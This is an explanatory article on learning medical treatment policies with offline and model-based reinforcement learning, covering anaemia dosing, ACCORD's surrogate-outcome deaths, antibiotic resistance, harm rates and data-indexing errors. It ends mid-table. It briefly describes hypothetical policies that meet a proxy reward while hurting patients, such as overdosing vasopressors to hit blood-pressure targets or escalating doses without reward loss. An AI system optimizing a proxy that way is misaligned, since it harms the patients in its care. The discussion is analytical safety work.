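# Delayed and out-of-distribution harms of machine-learned treatment policies, and how model-based reinforcement learning can limit them

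## Background: treatment policies, patient models and two kinds of side effect

A treatment policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on a patient's condition, applied repeatedly for as long as the illness lasts. Hospital dosing protocols and an experienced doctor's unwritten habits are both treatment policies. Since at least 2005, researchers have also tried to learn such rules from data using reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions with delayed consequences. A learned policy can improve the average outcome and still harm some patients. The harm may appear long after the decision that caused it, or it may occur because those patients differ from the ones in the data. A patient model predicts how a patient will change under each possible treatment, so researchers can use it to look for both kinds of harm before anyone receives the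 treatment.

### One patient, seen monthly

Patients whose kidneys have failed and who depend on haemodialysis often become anaemic, and most take an erythropoiesis-stimulating agent, a drug that makes the bone marrow produce more red blood cells. Guidelines suggest keeping haemoglobin between 10 and 11 or 11.5 grams per decilitre, according to *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, a pilot trial of individual dosing. Each month a clinician reads the patient's blood test and sets the next month's dose.

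The *state* $s_t$ describes the patient at visit $t$ by the haemoglobin level, its recent trend, the current dose, and perhaps sex and weight. The *action* $a_t$ is the treatment, here the dose. *Optimization of anemia treatment in hemodialysis patients via reinforcement learning* (Escandell-Montero, Chermisi and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem, and *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* lists the five weekly doses it allowed, from zero to 1.0 microgram per kilogram of body weight. The *transition* $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible state next month, given this month's state and dose. It is a probability because two patients with the same chart and dose will not respond identically. The *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$ scores the month, say 1 if the haemoglobin is in the target range and 0 otherwise. The *horizon* $H$ is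 the last visit that counts.

These elements, together with the distribution $d_0$ of patients at their first visit and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for such problems. "Markov" means that the next month's state depends only on the present state and action, which is rarely true if the state is a single month's chart. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, suggest that a partially observed version may suit health care best. In that version, the policy uses the history of observations because no single observation captures the patient's true condition.

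A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each treatment in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards when patients follow it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

If $\gamma = 1$, every month counts equally, but if $\gamma = 0.9$ per month, an event two years away counts about 8% as much as the same event today.

To compare doses at a single visit one needs the value of a state, $V$, and the value of a treatment in that state, $Q$. The Bellman equation ties each visit to the next:

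$$Q^{\pi}_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V^{\pi}_t(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}_t(s,a)$$

The value $Q$ of a dose is this month's score plus the average value of the states the patient may be in next month after taking it. The best policy picks the dose with the largest $Q$ at every visit.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. The patient's haemoglobin is below range today, ten visits remain after this one, and $\gamma$ is 1. A patient in range next month can expect 8 good months out of the ten, a patient still below range 6, and a patient who has overshot only 4, because a dose cannot go below zero and the clinician has to wait for the level to fall. The full dose brings 70% of such patients into range, leaves 10% below it and sends 20% above it. Half the dose brings 60% into range and leaves 40% below. This month scores zero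 either way, so

$$Q(\text{full}) = 0.7 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 4 = 7.0, \qquad Q(\text{half}) = 0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 6 = 7.2.$$

The full dose looks better at the next blood test but is the worse choice over the year. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) points out that each decision changes the patient's future health and which treatments will still be available later.

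### Learning the values, or learning the patient

Nobody knows $T$ for a real patient. Model-free methods don't need it, because they estimate $Q$ directly from recorded visits. Fitted Q iteration, for instance, starts by estimating $Q$ as zero everywhere. For each recorded month, it adds the month's reward to the highest $Q$ that the current estimate gives for the following state. It then fits a regression to those sums and repeats the process. Each round extends the estimate by one month, so it covers a year after twelve rounds.

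Escandell-Montero and colleagues applied this method to the treatment histories of 195 patients from centres in Italy and Portugal, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019). In simulation, the learned policy put 84.1% of patients in the haemoglobin range, against 54.5% under the standard protocol, with a mean dose about 5% lower. In the same simulation, ordinary Q-learning, a closely related method, did substantially worse than the protocol.

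Model-based methods estimate the transition itself. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which deals with sepsis, uses a patient model that takes a state and a candidate treatment and returns probabilities for the next state and the clinical outcomes. In the notation from above,

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim \hat{T}_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

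The hat marks an estimate of the true transition $T$, $\theta$ stands for the estimate's fitted parameters, and $o_t$ stands for the outcomes. Given a state and a candidate dose, we can draw a next state from the estimated model. Repeating this from each new state, with another dose each time, produces a simulated year.

Levine and colleagues describe several uses for such a model. One is to plan again at every visit, simulating many dose sequences and giving only the first dose of the best one. Another is to train a policy inside the model. A third is to generate artificial patient-months, add them to the real ones, and run a model-free method on the enlarged set. More than one of these uses appears in the anaemia literature. In *Optimal EPO dosing in hemodialysis patients*, Rogg, Fuertinger and colleagues plan doses in a mechanistic model of red-cell production, with parameters set for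 each patient. The group that first proposed reinforcement learning for renal anaemia later combined a simulated patient response with a learned dosing strategy.

Definitions of model-based reinforcement learning vary. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) limits the term to methods that use a model and also learn a value function or policy, which would exclude pure planning. In the broader sense, the term means choosing treatments by simulating their consequences in a patient model. This sense suits medicine better because a good physiological model may make a learned value function unnecessary.

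A clinician can check a patient model's simulations for harm more easily than a $Q$ value. The $Q$ value is one number, whereas a simulated course shows the haemoglobin in month four and the dose in month nine, and the clinician can object to either. The transition model can also be reused when the goal changes. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) studies this reuse. If a hospital decides to count strokes as well as haemoglobin, a model that already predicts strokes needs no new training, but the old $Q$ values no longer apply.

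However, every error in the model passes into the policy. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify bias, because the records it was built from already reflect the habits of particular physicians and institutions. There is also little clinical experience with such models. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of an empirically tested medical world model, the current name for a learned patient model. Most of the work they reviewed was retrospective, confined to one task or preclinical.

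### Why the learning has to happen offline

Reinforcement learning was originally based on trial and error, in which the learner acts, observes the result, and adjusts. A bad move in a game does no harm, but Levine and colleagues note that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy, and that using a half-trained one is out of the question. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), which covers diabetes and sepsis, calls direct exploration on patients unsafe and infeasible. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that researchers do experiment in milder forms of care, such as by randomising the messages that health apps send, but a drug dose calls for much more evidence beforehand.

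Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of recorded transitions $\mathcal{D} = \{(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})\}$. The clinicians who chose these actions followed some behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, usually unwritten. The target policy $\pi$ is the learned policy that a hospital might use instead. To do better than $\pi_\beta$, $\pi$ must sometimes choose different actions, and the records hold little or no direct evidence of what would have happened if clinicians had taken them.

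The Bellman equation makes this worse. Suppose two doses each have a true value of 5. Clinicians used one of them 500 times in patients like this, so its estimate is close to 5. They used the other only twice, so its estimate might be 3 or 7. An estimate of 3 has no effect, but the maximisation selects an estimate of 7, and the inflated figure then feeds into the value of every earlier visit. Trial and error would correct the mistake over the next few patients, but nothing corrects it offline. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes how value learning on fixed data can assign falsely high values to treatments with too little support.

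### Harm that comes late

A treatment decision has a delayed side effect when it causes harm that appears only after later decision points. The policy's score excludes this harm if it appears beyond the horizon, because the sum in $J$ stops at $H$, or if the reward doesn't measure it.

This can easily happen with the dialysis patient. Haemoglobin targets well above the current range are associated with more clots, heart attacks, strokes and deaths, which is why the guidelines set the upper limit where they do. The dose itself may also matter, since *Individualized anemia management in a dialysis facility* reports that a large dose combined with failure to reach the target may be associated with a higher cardiovascular risk. The reward described above gives one point per month in range, summed over a year. If a patient barely responds to the drug, a policy can raise the dose at every visit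 without losing reward, because months out of range score zero at any dose. A stroke in month 20 wouldn't reduce the reward either, because it happens after the year has ended.

More records would not necessarily expose the danger. Randomised trials that aimed for high haemoglobin produced different results from observational studies of patients with similar levels. One plausible reason is that a patient who reaches a high level easily is healthier than one who needs large doses to get there.

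The same problem can develop faster in intensive care. Gottesman and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for meeting blood pressure targets. It could meet them by giving excessive doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and cause long-term harm. The example is hypothetical, but such harm could arise without unusual conditions.

### Harm to patients the data hardly contain

An out-of-distribution patient is one whose state, history or response to treatment is rare or absent in the training data. In a training set of 195 patients, a trait that occurs in one person in a hundred will appear in about two. Data from two patients cannot show the effect of each of five doses at each level of haemoglobin, so for a new patient with that trait the policy relies on what the regression learned from everybody else. This matters in anaemia because response to the drug varies widely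 between patients.

A whole hospital's patient population can also be out of distribution. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a policy that works well on average across several institutions but is then used on a different population at a new site, or on one that changes over time (non-stationary dynamics). The paper proposes deferral, which means passing uncertain decisions back to a clinician.

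Both harms come from the policy's choice of doses, and their order, for a particular patient. They differ from pharmacological side effects, the kind listed on a drug's leaflet, which come from the drug whoever prescribes it. A reward can include the known pharmacological side effects. A clot may be both a pharmacological side effect and a harm of the policy, if the drug can cause clots and the policy's dosing caused this one. "Negative side effects" has another meaning in AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines them as the damage a system does when its designers' objective ignores parts of the world that matter.

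### How an ordinary patient becomes an unusual one

A patient can start out typical and end up out of distribution because of the treatment. Suppose clinicians see patients monthly and raise the dose at 30% of visits. If these choices were independent, six raises in a row would occur in $0.3^6$, or about 7 in 10,000, of six-month stretches. Among 195 patients followed for six months, the expected number of cases would be 0.14. A policy that raises the dose six times in a row therefore takes a common action at each visit, but it brings the patient to a state that the records probably don't cover.

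In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) examine conservative Q-learning, a popular method that lowers the estimated value of treatments absent from the data. Their central objection is that it penalises unusual actions but not unusual states, which a series of familiar actions can still reach. Their tests used only past sepsis records, but the objection is logical and does not depend on those results.

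Levine and colleagues present a theorem on how a learner's errors can accumulate. Suppose the learner is given the correct treatment for every state in the records and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on similar states. The best possible guarantee on its expected number of errors over $H$ visits still grows as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states and further errors there. If the learner could get the correct treatment for the states its own policy reaches, the bound would grow only as $H\varepsilon$. For twelve visits and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring a constant factor, the bounds are 1.44 and 0.12 errors. These are worst cases, but real records give the learner less than the theorem assumes, because they show what clinicians did, which may not be the correct treatment.

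Reducing late harm can therefore increase the risk of out-of-distribution harm. The natural remedy for late harm is to simulate further ahead, but each extra month of simulation is another chance to drift into states where the patient model has no data. The risk is greatest for policies that differ most from past practice. Zhao treats the size of that difference as an indicator of how much of the proposed treatment remains untested.

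### What an average leaves out

Suppose a new policy improves the health score of 90% of patients by 5 points and worsens that of the remaining 10% by 20. The mean change is

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 4.5 - 2.0 = +2.5.$$

The policy counts as an improvement even though it badly harms one patient in ten, and the mean would not fall to zero until those patients lost 45 points each. A rival policy that gave every patient 2 points would harm nobody, but any method that maximises $J$ would reject it. This happens even when the arithmetic and the learning are correct, because $J$ is an expectation, so one patient's gain can offset another's loss.

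In the anaemia result, 54.5% of simulated patients were in range under the protocol and 84.1% under the learned policy. The share of patients made worse by the learned policy could be zero, if everyone in range under the protocol stayed in range, or as high as 15.9%, if everyone out of range under the learned policy had been in range under the protocol. Finding this share, known as the harm rate, requires running the same simulated patients under both policies and counting those who do worse.

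## Choosing the outcome, the time horizon and the measure of harm

Before learning starts, someone has to decide what the reward measures, how many months to include, and how much later months count relative to earlier ones. Any of these choices can leave a delayed harm out of the objective $J$, and an algorithm that maximizes $J$ perfectly can then recommend the harmful treatment.

### How discounting hides a late harm

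Take a treatment that brings a gain of 1 now and a loss of 10 after 24 monthly steps. Its contribution to $J$ is

$$1 - 10\,\gamma^{24}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss counts as about 0.8, so the treatment scores +0.2 and looks good. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss counts as about 7.9 and the treatment scores −6.9, although the patient's course is the same. The score changes sign at $\gamma \approx 0.909$, so a programmer choosing between 0.90 and 0.92 is also choosing, probably without realising it, whether this harm outweighs the benefit. A 12-month horizon would leave out the loss entirely, just as it would leave out the dialysis patient's stroke in month 20.

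The discount factor $\gamma$ applies once per step, so its effect over a given period depends on the length of a step. In intensive care, a policy might choose a treatment every four hours, which makes 180 steps in 30 days. A factor of 0.99 gives distant harms substantial weight under monthly dosing, but here it leaves a harm at 30 days with only 16% of its weight. It is safer to calculate the factor from how delayed the harm may be and how much weight it should keep. If strokes up to two years away should keep at least 80% of their weight, monthly dosing needs $\gamma \geq 0.8^{1/24}$, or about 0.991.

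With a high discount factor, errors in the estimated values travel further back through the Bellman equation. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound on how far a policy learned by fitted Q iteration can fall short of the best one. One term of the bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and another with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by 100 and 1,000. Real errors may grow much less than this worst-case bound, but learning a policy with a high discount factor generally takes more data, which tempts researchers to discount heavily.

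### When the marker improves and more patients die

Lengthening the time horizon does not help if the reward doesn't measure the harm. Because deaths and strokes take years to accumulate and blood test results are ready within a week, researchers often reward a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. In type 2 diabetes the usual surrogate is HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

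The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to normal would protect the heart. It randomised 10,251 patients with a median HbA1c of 8.1%, about a third of whom already had cardiovascular disease. The intensive group aimed for a level below 6.0%, and the standard group for 7.0 to 7.9%. Intensive treatment did lower HbA1c; *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* gives final levels of 6.4% and 7.5%. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, against 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46) and roughly one extra death per hundred patients. The investigators stopped the glucose part of the trial after about three and a half years. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that they had planned to run it for 5.6 years.

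A policy rewarded for low HbA1c would have learned to treat patients the way the intensive group was treated. Rewarding the trial's primary outcome, a composite of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death, might not have prevented this. That outcome occurred in 352 patients in the intensive group and 371 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but it favours intensive treatment, even though more patients died in that group.

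The cause of the extra deaths is still disputed. Many clinicians suspected severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), which affected 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group. However, later analyses described in *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* found other independent predictors of death, including a starting HbA1c above 8.5% and self-reported nerve damage. In ADVANCE, a trial of similar size, the intensive group also reached an HbA1c of 6.4%, but deaths did not change significantly. One reanalysis of ACCORD, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, reports a benefit after adjusting for patients who switched treatment. That adjustment requires modelling assumptions that the randomised comparison does not, and it estimates a different effect. Patients under a real treatment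 policy will also switch, so comparing the groups as randomised is closer to what a hospital would see.

A surrogate is safe to use only if the treatment affects the final outcome entirely through the surrogate. Suppose that, per 1,000 patients, lowering HbA1c by one point prevents 5 deaths, but the extra drugs needed to lower it cause 15 deaths in other ways. A calculation based on HbA1c would predict 5 fewer deaths, when the treatment would lead to 10 more. Measuring HbA1c more accurately would not reveal the mistake, because the drugs cause those 15 deaths through effects that HbA1c does not reflect.

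### Long-term effects from short studies

A three-month trial provides no data on the second year, so any estimate for that year rests on assumptions. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) compares two ways to make such an estimate. The surrogate method measures markers at the end of the trial and uses older records to predict what happens to patients with those markers. The other method learns the dynamics, meaning the transition from one period to the next under the new treatment, and applies that transition repeatedly.

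Suppose a drug taken every month lowers kidney function by one point a month, and a trial follows patients for three. The surrogate method finds a loss of 3 points and looks up how earlier patients with that level fared. They never took the drug, so their kidney function stayed where it was, and the method predicts a loss of 3 points at month 24. The learned dynamics predict 24 points. In symbols, with $a=1$ for the new drug and $a=0$ for no drug, the surrogate method replaces

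$$p(s_{t+k} \mid s_t, a=1) \quad \text{with} \quad p(s_{t+k} \mid s_t, a=0)$$

for every period after the trial. Tran and colleagues show that it therefore estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the trial does, even if all its own assumptions hold. That may be fine for a single course of tablets, but most treatment policies for chronic illness continue for years.

Learned dynamics avoid this error but require other assumptions. The current state must contain enough information to predict the next one without further history. The treatment must also keep having the same effect over time. Background levels may drift, provided they drift equally with and without the treatment, but if the kidney damage speeds up in month 12, the forecast of 24 points will be too low. The trial must also include treated and untreated patients in every relevant state, including the poor states that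 patients reach only after long treatment. A three-month trial may include very few patients in those poor states, which makes such patients out-of-distribution in the sense of the previous section. Neither method can detect damage that does not affect anything the trial measured.

### A harm that falls on the next patient

An antibiotic prescription that cures one patient can leave resistant bacteria that later infect another. A reward based on each patient's recovery omits this harm. The state also has to include resistance, or the policy cannot take the harm into account. *abx_amr_simulator* (2026), a software environment for studying prescribing policies, treats each prescription as an action and includes the community's level of resistance in the state.

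*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Liu, 2026) models a ward with 200 patient slots over 30 days. Susceptible and resistant bacteria compete inside each patient and spread between patients, and the resistant ones grow less well without an antibiotic. The prescribing policy chooses among antibiotics that differ in how fast they kill, what they cost and how well they still work against resistant strains. Its reward puts cure, resistance, cost and adverse effects on one scale. Liu trained the policy with proximal policy optimization, which improves it in small steps through trial and error that is harmless in a simulator.

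Over 50 test runs, the mean share of resistant bacteria at the end was 48.24% under the learned policy and 62.63% under random prescribing. Among patients who were ever infected, 48.18% met the model's definition of cure under the learned policy, compared with 32.85% under random prescribing. However, random prescribing is a weak baseline, and the simulation is not based on hospital data. Thirty days is also a short time over which to measure a harm that can build up over years.

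Liu also varied the weight on resistance. The policy trained with the highest resistance penalty ended with *more* resistance than the others, and it cured fewer patients. If training were perfect and the penalty applied to exactly the quantity being reported, this could not happen. Let $B$ be the rest of the reward and $C$ the expected resistance. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy at weight $\lambda_1$ and $\pi_2$ the best at a higher weight $\lambda_2$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

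$$B_1 - \lambda_1 C_1 \geq B_2 - \lambda_1 C_2, \qquad B_2 - \lambda_2 C_2 \geq B_1 - \lambda_2 C_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(C_1 - C_2) \geq 0$, so $C_2$ cannot exceed $C_1$. The training may therefore have stopped short of the best policy, or the penalty may have applied to something other than resistance on the last day. Chance variation between runs could also contribute. In any of these cases, raising the weight on a harm doesn't guarantee less of it, so the harm has to be measured again after training.

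### Worse off than under the alternative

The simulation shows the ward's resistance level, but harm to an individual patient is harder to observe, because a patient who does badly on a new drug might have done worse on the old one. A patient suffers counterfactual harm when they do worse than they would have done under a stated alternative. If $Y(1)$ is the patient's outcome under the new treatment and $Y(0)$ is the outcome under the old, the harm rate is the probability that $Y(1) < Y(0)$. Each patient receives only one treatment, so even a larger trial would not reveal both outcomes for any patient.

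A trial can still limit the possibilities. Suppose 60% of patients recover on the new drug and 50% on the old. With recovery rates $p_1$ and $p_0$, the harm rate must lie between

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1),$$

here between 0 and 40%. The range of 0 to 15.9% for the simulated anaemia patients came from the same reasoning.

Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are men, and 90% of men recover on the new drug and 40% on the old. The other half are women, and 30% of women recover on the new drug and 60% on the old. The overall recovery rates are unchanged, but the harm rate is now between 0 and 10% for men and between 30 and 60% for women, which puts the overall harm rate between 15 and 35%. We can now conclude from the trial that the new drug harms at least 15% of patients, although it raises the average recovery rate.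 An obvious remedy is to keep women on the old drug.

A patient model can run the same simulated patient twice, once on each drug, but the modeller has to assume how chance in one run relates to chance in the other. For example, a patient who is lucky on one drug may or may not also have been lucky on the other. Records cannot settle this, so two models that fit the records equally well can give different harm rates.

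Li and colleagues make that assumption explicit. They assume that a patient's outcomes under the two treatments follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The harm rate of treatment $a$ relative to a reference treatment $a'$ in state $x$ is then

$$\mathrm{HR}(x; a, a') = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x,a') - r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the mean outcome, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. If the new treatment is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% at $\rho = 0$, 16% at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 1% at $\rho = 0.9$. The data are the same each time. The authors recommend trying a range of values for $\rho$, since nobody can estimate it from the records.

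Their method subtracts a penalty from every recorded outcome,

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{HR}(X_t; a, a'),$$

and runs fitted Q iteration on the result. The weight $\beta$ sets how much average outcome a hospital would give up to harm fewer people. In their illustration, four patients choose between surgery and medication at two visits. Giving everyone surgery both times yields a total outcome of 30 and a harm rate of one half. Switching to medication at the second visit gives up a single point and halves the harm rate.

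The larger test used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over 60 months. The authors grouped the drug combinations into four treatments and took one of them as the reference. They then estimated the results from the recorded courses by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that agree with the policy under test. With $\rho = 0$ they obtained:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
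|---|---|---|
| Recorded treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned, harm ignored | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned, $\beta = 3$ | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Learned, $\beta = 5$ | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Learned, $\beta = 7$ | 5.095 | 0.065 |

At $\beta = 5$ the harm rate falls by 70% and the outcome by 16%. The paper calls the outcomes comparable, which is generous, though all the learned policies score far above the recorded treatment. At other values of $\rho$, the same $\beta$ cuts harm by 58 or 59%. This check on $\rho$ may be weaker than it looks, because the policy that ignores harm has a harm rate of 0.268 at every $\rho$, although the formula makes the rate depend on $\rho$. The paper seems to vary $\rho$ in training but not in scoring.

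The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result, and that patients respond the same way throughout the 60 months. A more serious limitation for delayed harm is that HR compares outcomes at the same time step. A drug that does better than the reference this month but damages the kidneys in month 20 gets no harm penalty this month. One could compare total outcomes over the whole course instead, but the correlation would then have to describe two entire futures of the same patient.

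A harm rate counts a loss of 1 point and a loss of 20 points alike. Li and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the harm value, which is the average loss across all patients, with unharmed patients counted as zero. In the earlier example, where one patient in ten loses 20 points, the harm rate is 10% and the harm value is 2. The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of measure, because a treatment can look harmless next to a poor alternative. For a hospital, the natural reference is its present practice, and the method can use a whole policy as the reference.

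### States from which no treatment helps

Sometimes the decisive harm happens well before the outcome. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The patient may live for hours or days after entering it, while clinicians continue treatment. Analysts who look for the mistake just before death will look too late, because the decision that mattered was the one that led into the dead end.

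Their method was an early attempt to learn which treatments to avoid when the records can't show which is best. It gives a reward of −1 for death and zero for everything else, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$. If $Q_D$ is the optimal value under this reward, $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the probability of death after treatment $a$ in state $s$, assuming the best treatment at every later step. It equals 1 for every treatment in a dead end. This interpretation requires $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain death 24 steps away would appear as a risk of 8%.

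The method then limits how often a policy may choose each treatment:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \leq 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

If a treatment carries at least an 80% risk of death even with perfect care afterwards, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. A second network estimates the chance that the patient can still recover, and the method flags a state only when both networks indicate danger.

In intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Fatemi and colleagues estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The estimated values also deteriorated markedly 4 to 8 hours before clinicians visibly intervened. These findings are retrospective, and the records contain only treatments that clinicians tried. A dead end is a state from which no possible treatment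 would save the patient, so some of the apparent dead ends might have been survivable. Sicker patients also receive more aggressive treatment, which can make the treatment look more dangerous than it is. However, value networks tend to overestimate, which here means underestimating the risk of death, so the method will also miss some real dead ends.

### Penalties and hard limits

A penalty lets the policy trade harm against benefit, whereas a hard limit sets the most harm allowed. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) tests a penalty in simulated early drug trials, which look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. With a small penalty on severe toxicity, the policy identified the right dose in 56% of simulated trials, and the unsafe-patient fraction was 0.18. Without the penalty, it found the right dose in about 60%, but the unsafe fraction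 rose to between 0.32 and 0.36. The penalty was clearly worthwhile, but the 0.18 was a result of training, not a limit that anyone had set. A hospital that wanted at most 0.10 would have to adjust the penalty's weight and train the policy again.

The alternative is to maximise the outcome subject to an explicit ceiling $\delta$ on harm:

$$\max_\pi J_Y(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\mathrm{HR}}(\pi) \leq \delta.$$

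Here $J_Y$ is the expected sum of outcomes and $J_{\mathrm{HR}}$ the expected sum of harm rates. Li and colleagues show that for every penalty weight, some ceiling leads to the same policy. But a penalty weight may not lead to every policy that a ceiling can select. For example, suppose three policies have outcomes of 6.0, 5.2 and 5.0 and harm of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A penalty weight $\beta$ below 4 selects the first policy, and a weight above 4 selects the third. No weight selects the middle policy, but a ceiling of 0.15 does. Randomly assigning 40% of patients to the first policy and the rest to the third would meet the same ceiling with a higher average outcome of 5.4, but some patients would then get the riskier policy by chance.

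A limit on average harm still permits serious harm to particular patients. The dead-end rule is stricter because it applies to every treatment in every state, but it can be impossible to satisfy. If five treatments are available and each carries a 90% risk of death, the rule allows each at most 10% of the time. Together they cover at most 50% of cases, which leaves the policy with no permitted treatment in the rest. A designer must decide in advance what happens in those cases, such as having a clinician take over.

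The discount factor also applies to both harm terms above. Li and colleagues' $J_{\mathrm{HR}}$ discounts harm at the same rate as benefit, so a late harm uses up little of the allowance. Over a fixed horizon, a designer can avoid this by discounting the benefits but counting every harm in full.

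## Preparing patient records and building the patient model

Once the outcome and the limits on harm are settled, researchers must turn hospital records into the transitions $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ from which a patient model learns. Clinicians keep records to care for patients and to bill for that care, so measurements come at irregular times, and a very sick patient has far more of them than one who is recovering. Researchers have to decide how to fill the gaps, what counts as one decision, and which treatment belongs to which state. They usually prepare the training and test data in the same way, so the test results can look excellent despite a mistake at this stage.

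### Pairing a treatment with the wrong state

Most sepsis studies divide each hospital stay into four-hour windows. Sun and Tang (2025) question this convention in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. The software summarises the vital signs in each window as a state and the drugs as an action. Giving both the same index is a mistake, because the summary exists only once the window has ended, and by then the clinician has already chosen the drugs. Tang, Parbhoo, Wiens and Yao described this error in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

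Suppose a patient in septic shock has an average blood pressure of 58 during the first four hours and receives no drug. At hour 4 the clinician starts a high dose of a vasopressor, and the pressure rises. The clinician then lowers the dose and finally stops the drug.

| Window | State: average pressure | Treatment, wrongly indexed | Treatment, correctly indexed | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
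| 0–4 h | 58 | none | high dose | 74 |
| 4–8 h | 74 | high dose | low dose | 76 |
| 8–12 h | 76 | low dose | none | 75 |

With the correct index, a high dose at a pressure of 58 leads to a pressure of 74. With the wrong one, the patient appears to get no drug at 58 and recover anyway, then get a high dose at 74 that adds only 2. A policy trained on many such records would withhold the drug from patients in shock and give it to patients whose pressure is nearly normal. The 74 is an average over hours 4 to 8, so the wrong index puts the effect of the high dose into the state that should come before the decision to give it.

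In simulations based on real clinical data, policies trained this way recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states, according to Emory University. They did not change simulated mortality. With the error corrected, mortality fell by 8 to 10%, though Emory doesn't say whether that is a relative reduction or percentage points. The researchers found the error in 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own earlier work. If the test data have the same misalignment, the policy still scores well, so nobody notices the error.

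The fix is one line of code that shifts the action index back by one step, so that the drugs given between hours 4 and 8 are paired with the state at hour 4. Some misalignment remains. If blood pressure falls at hour 6 and the clinician reacts at hour 7, the corrected index still pairs that reaction with the state at hour 4. Shorter windows would reduce this problem, but many of them would contain no new measurements.

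Fixed windows also hide when clinicians actually made decisions. A clinician may look at one patient after 20 minutes and at another after 6 hours, but a regular grid replaces both intervals with the same fixed one. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the effect of this resampling in a simple navigation task and in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Policies learned from resampled data did significantly worse when they made decisions in the simulator, and standard evaluations on past data could miss the drop. A related simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that retrospective evaluation can't detect the weakness when the evaluation data was resampled in a similar way. It recommends methods that keep the natural intervals between decisions.

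### Why treated patients die more often

Even perfectly indexed records can be misleading because clinicians give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, a problem called confounding by severity. For example, a model might put 100 patients in the same state even though half of them are in shock, which their clinicians can see but the state doesn't include.

| | Drug: patients | Drug: deaths | No drug: patients | No drug: deaths |
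|---|---|---|---|---|
| In shock | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Not in shock | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 6 (15%) |
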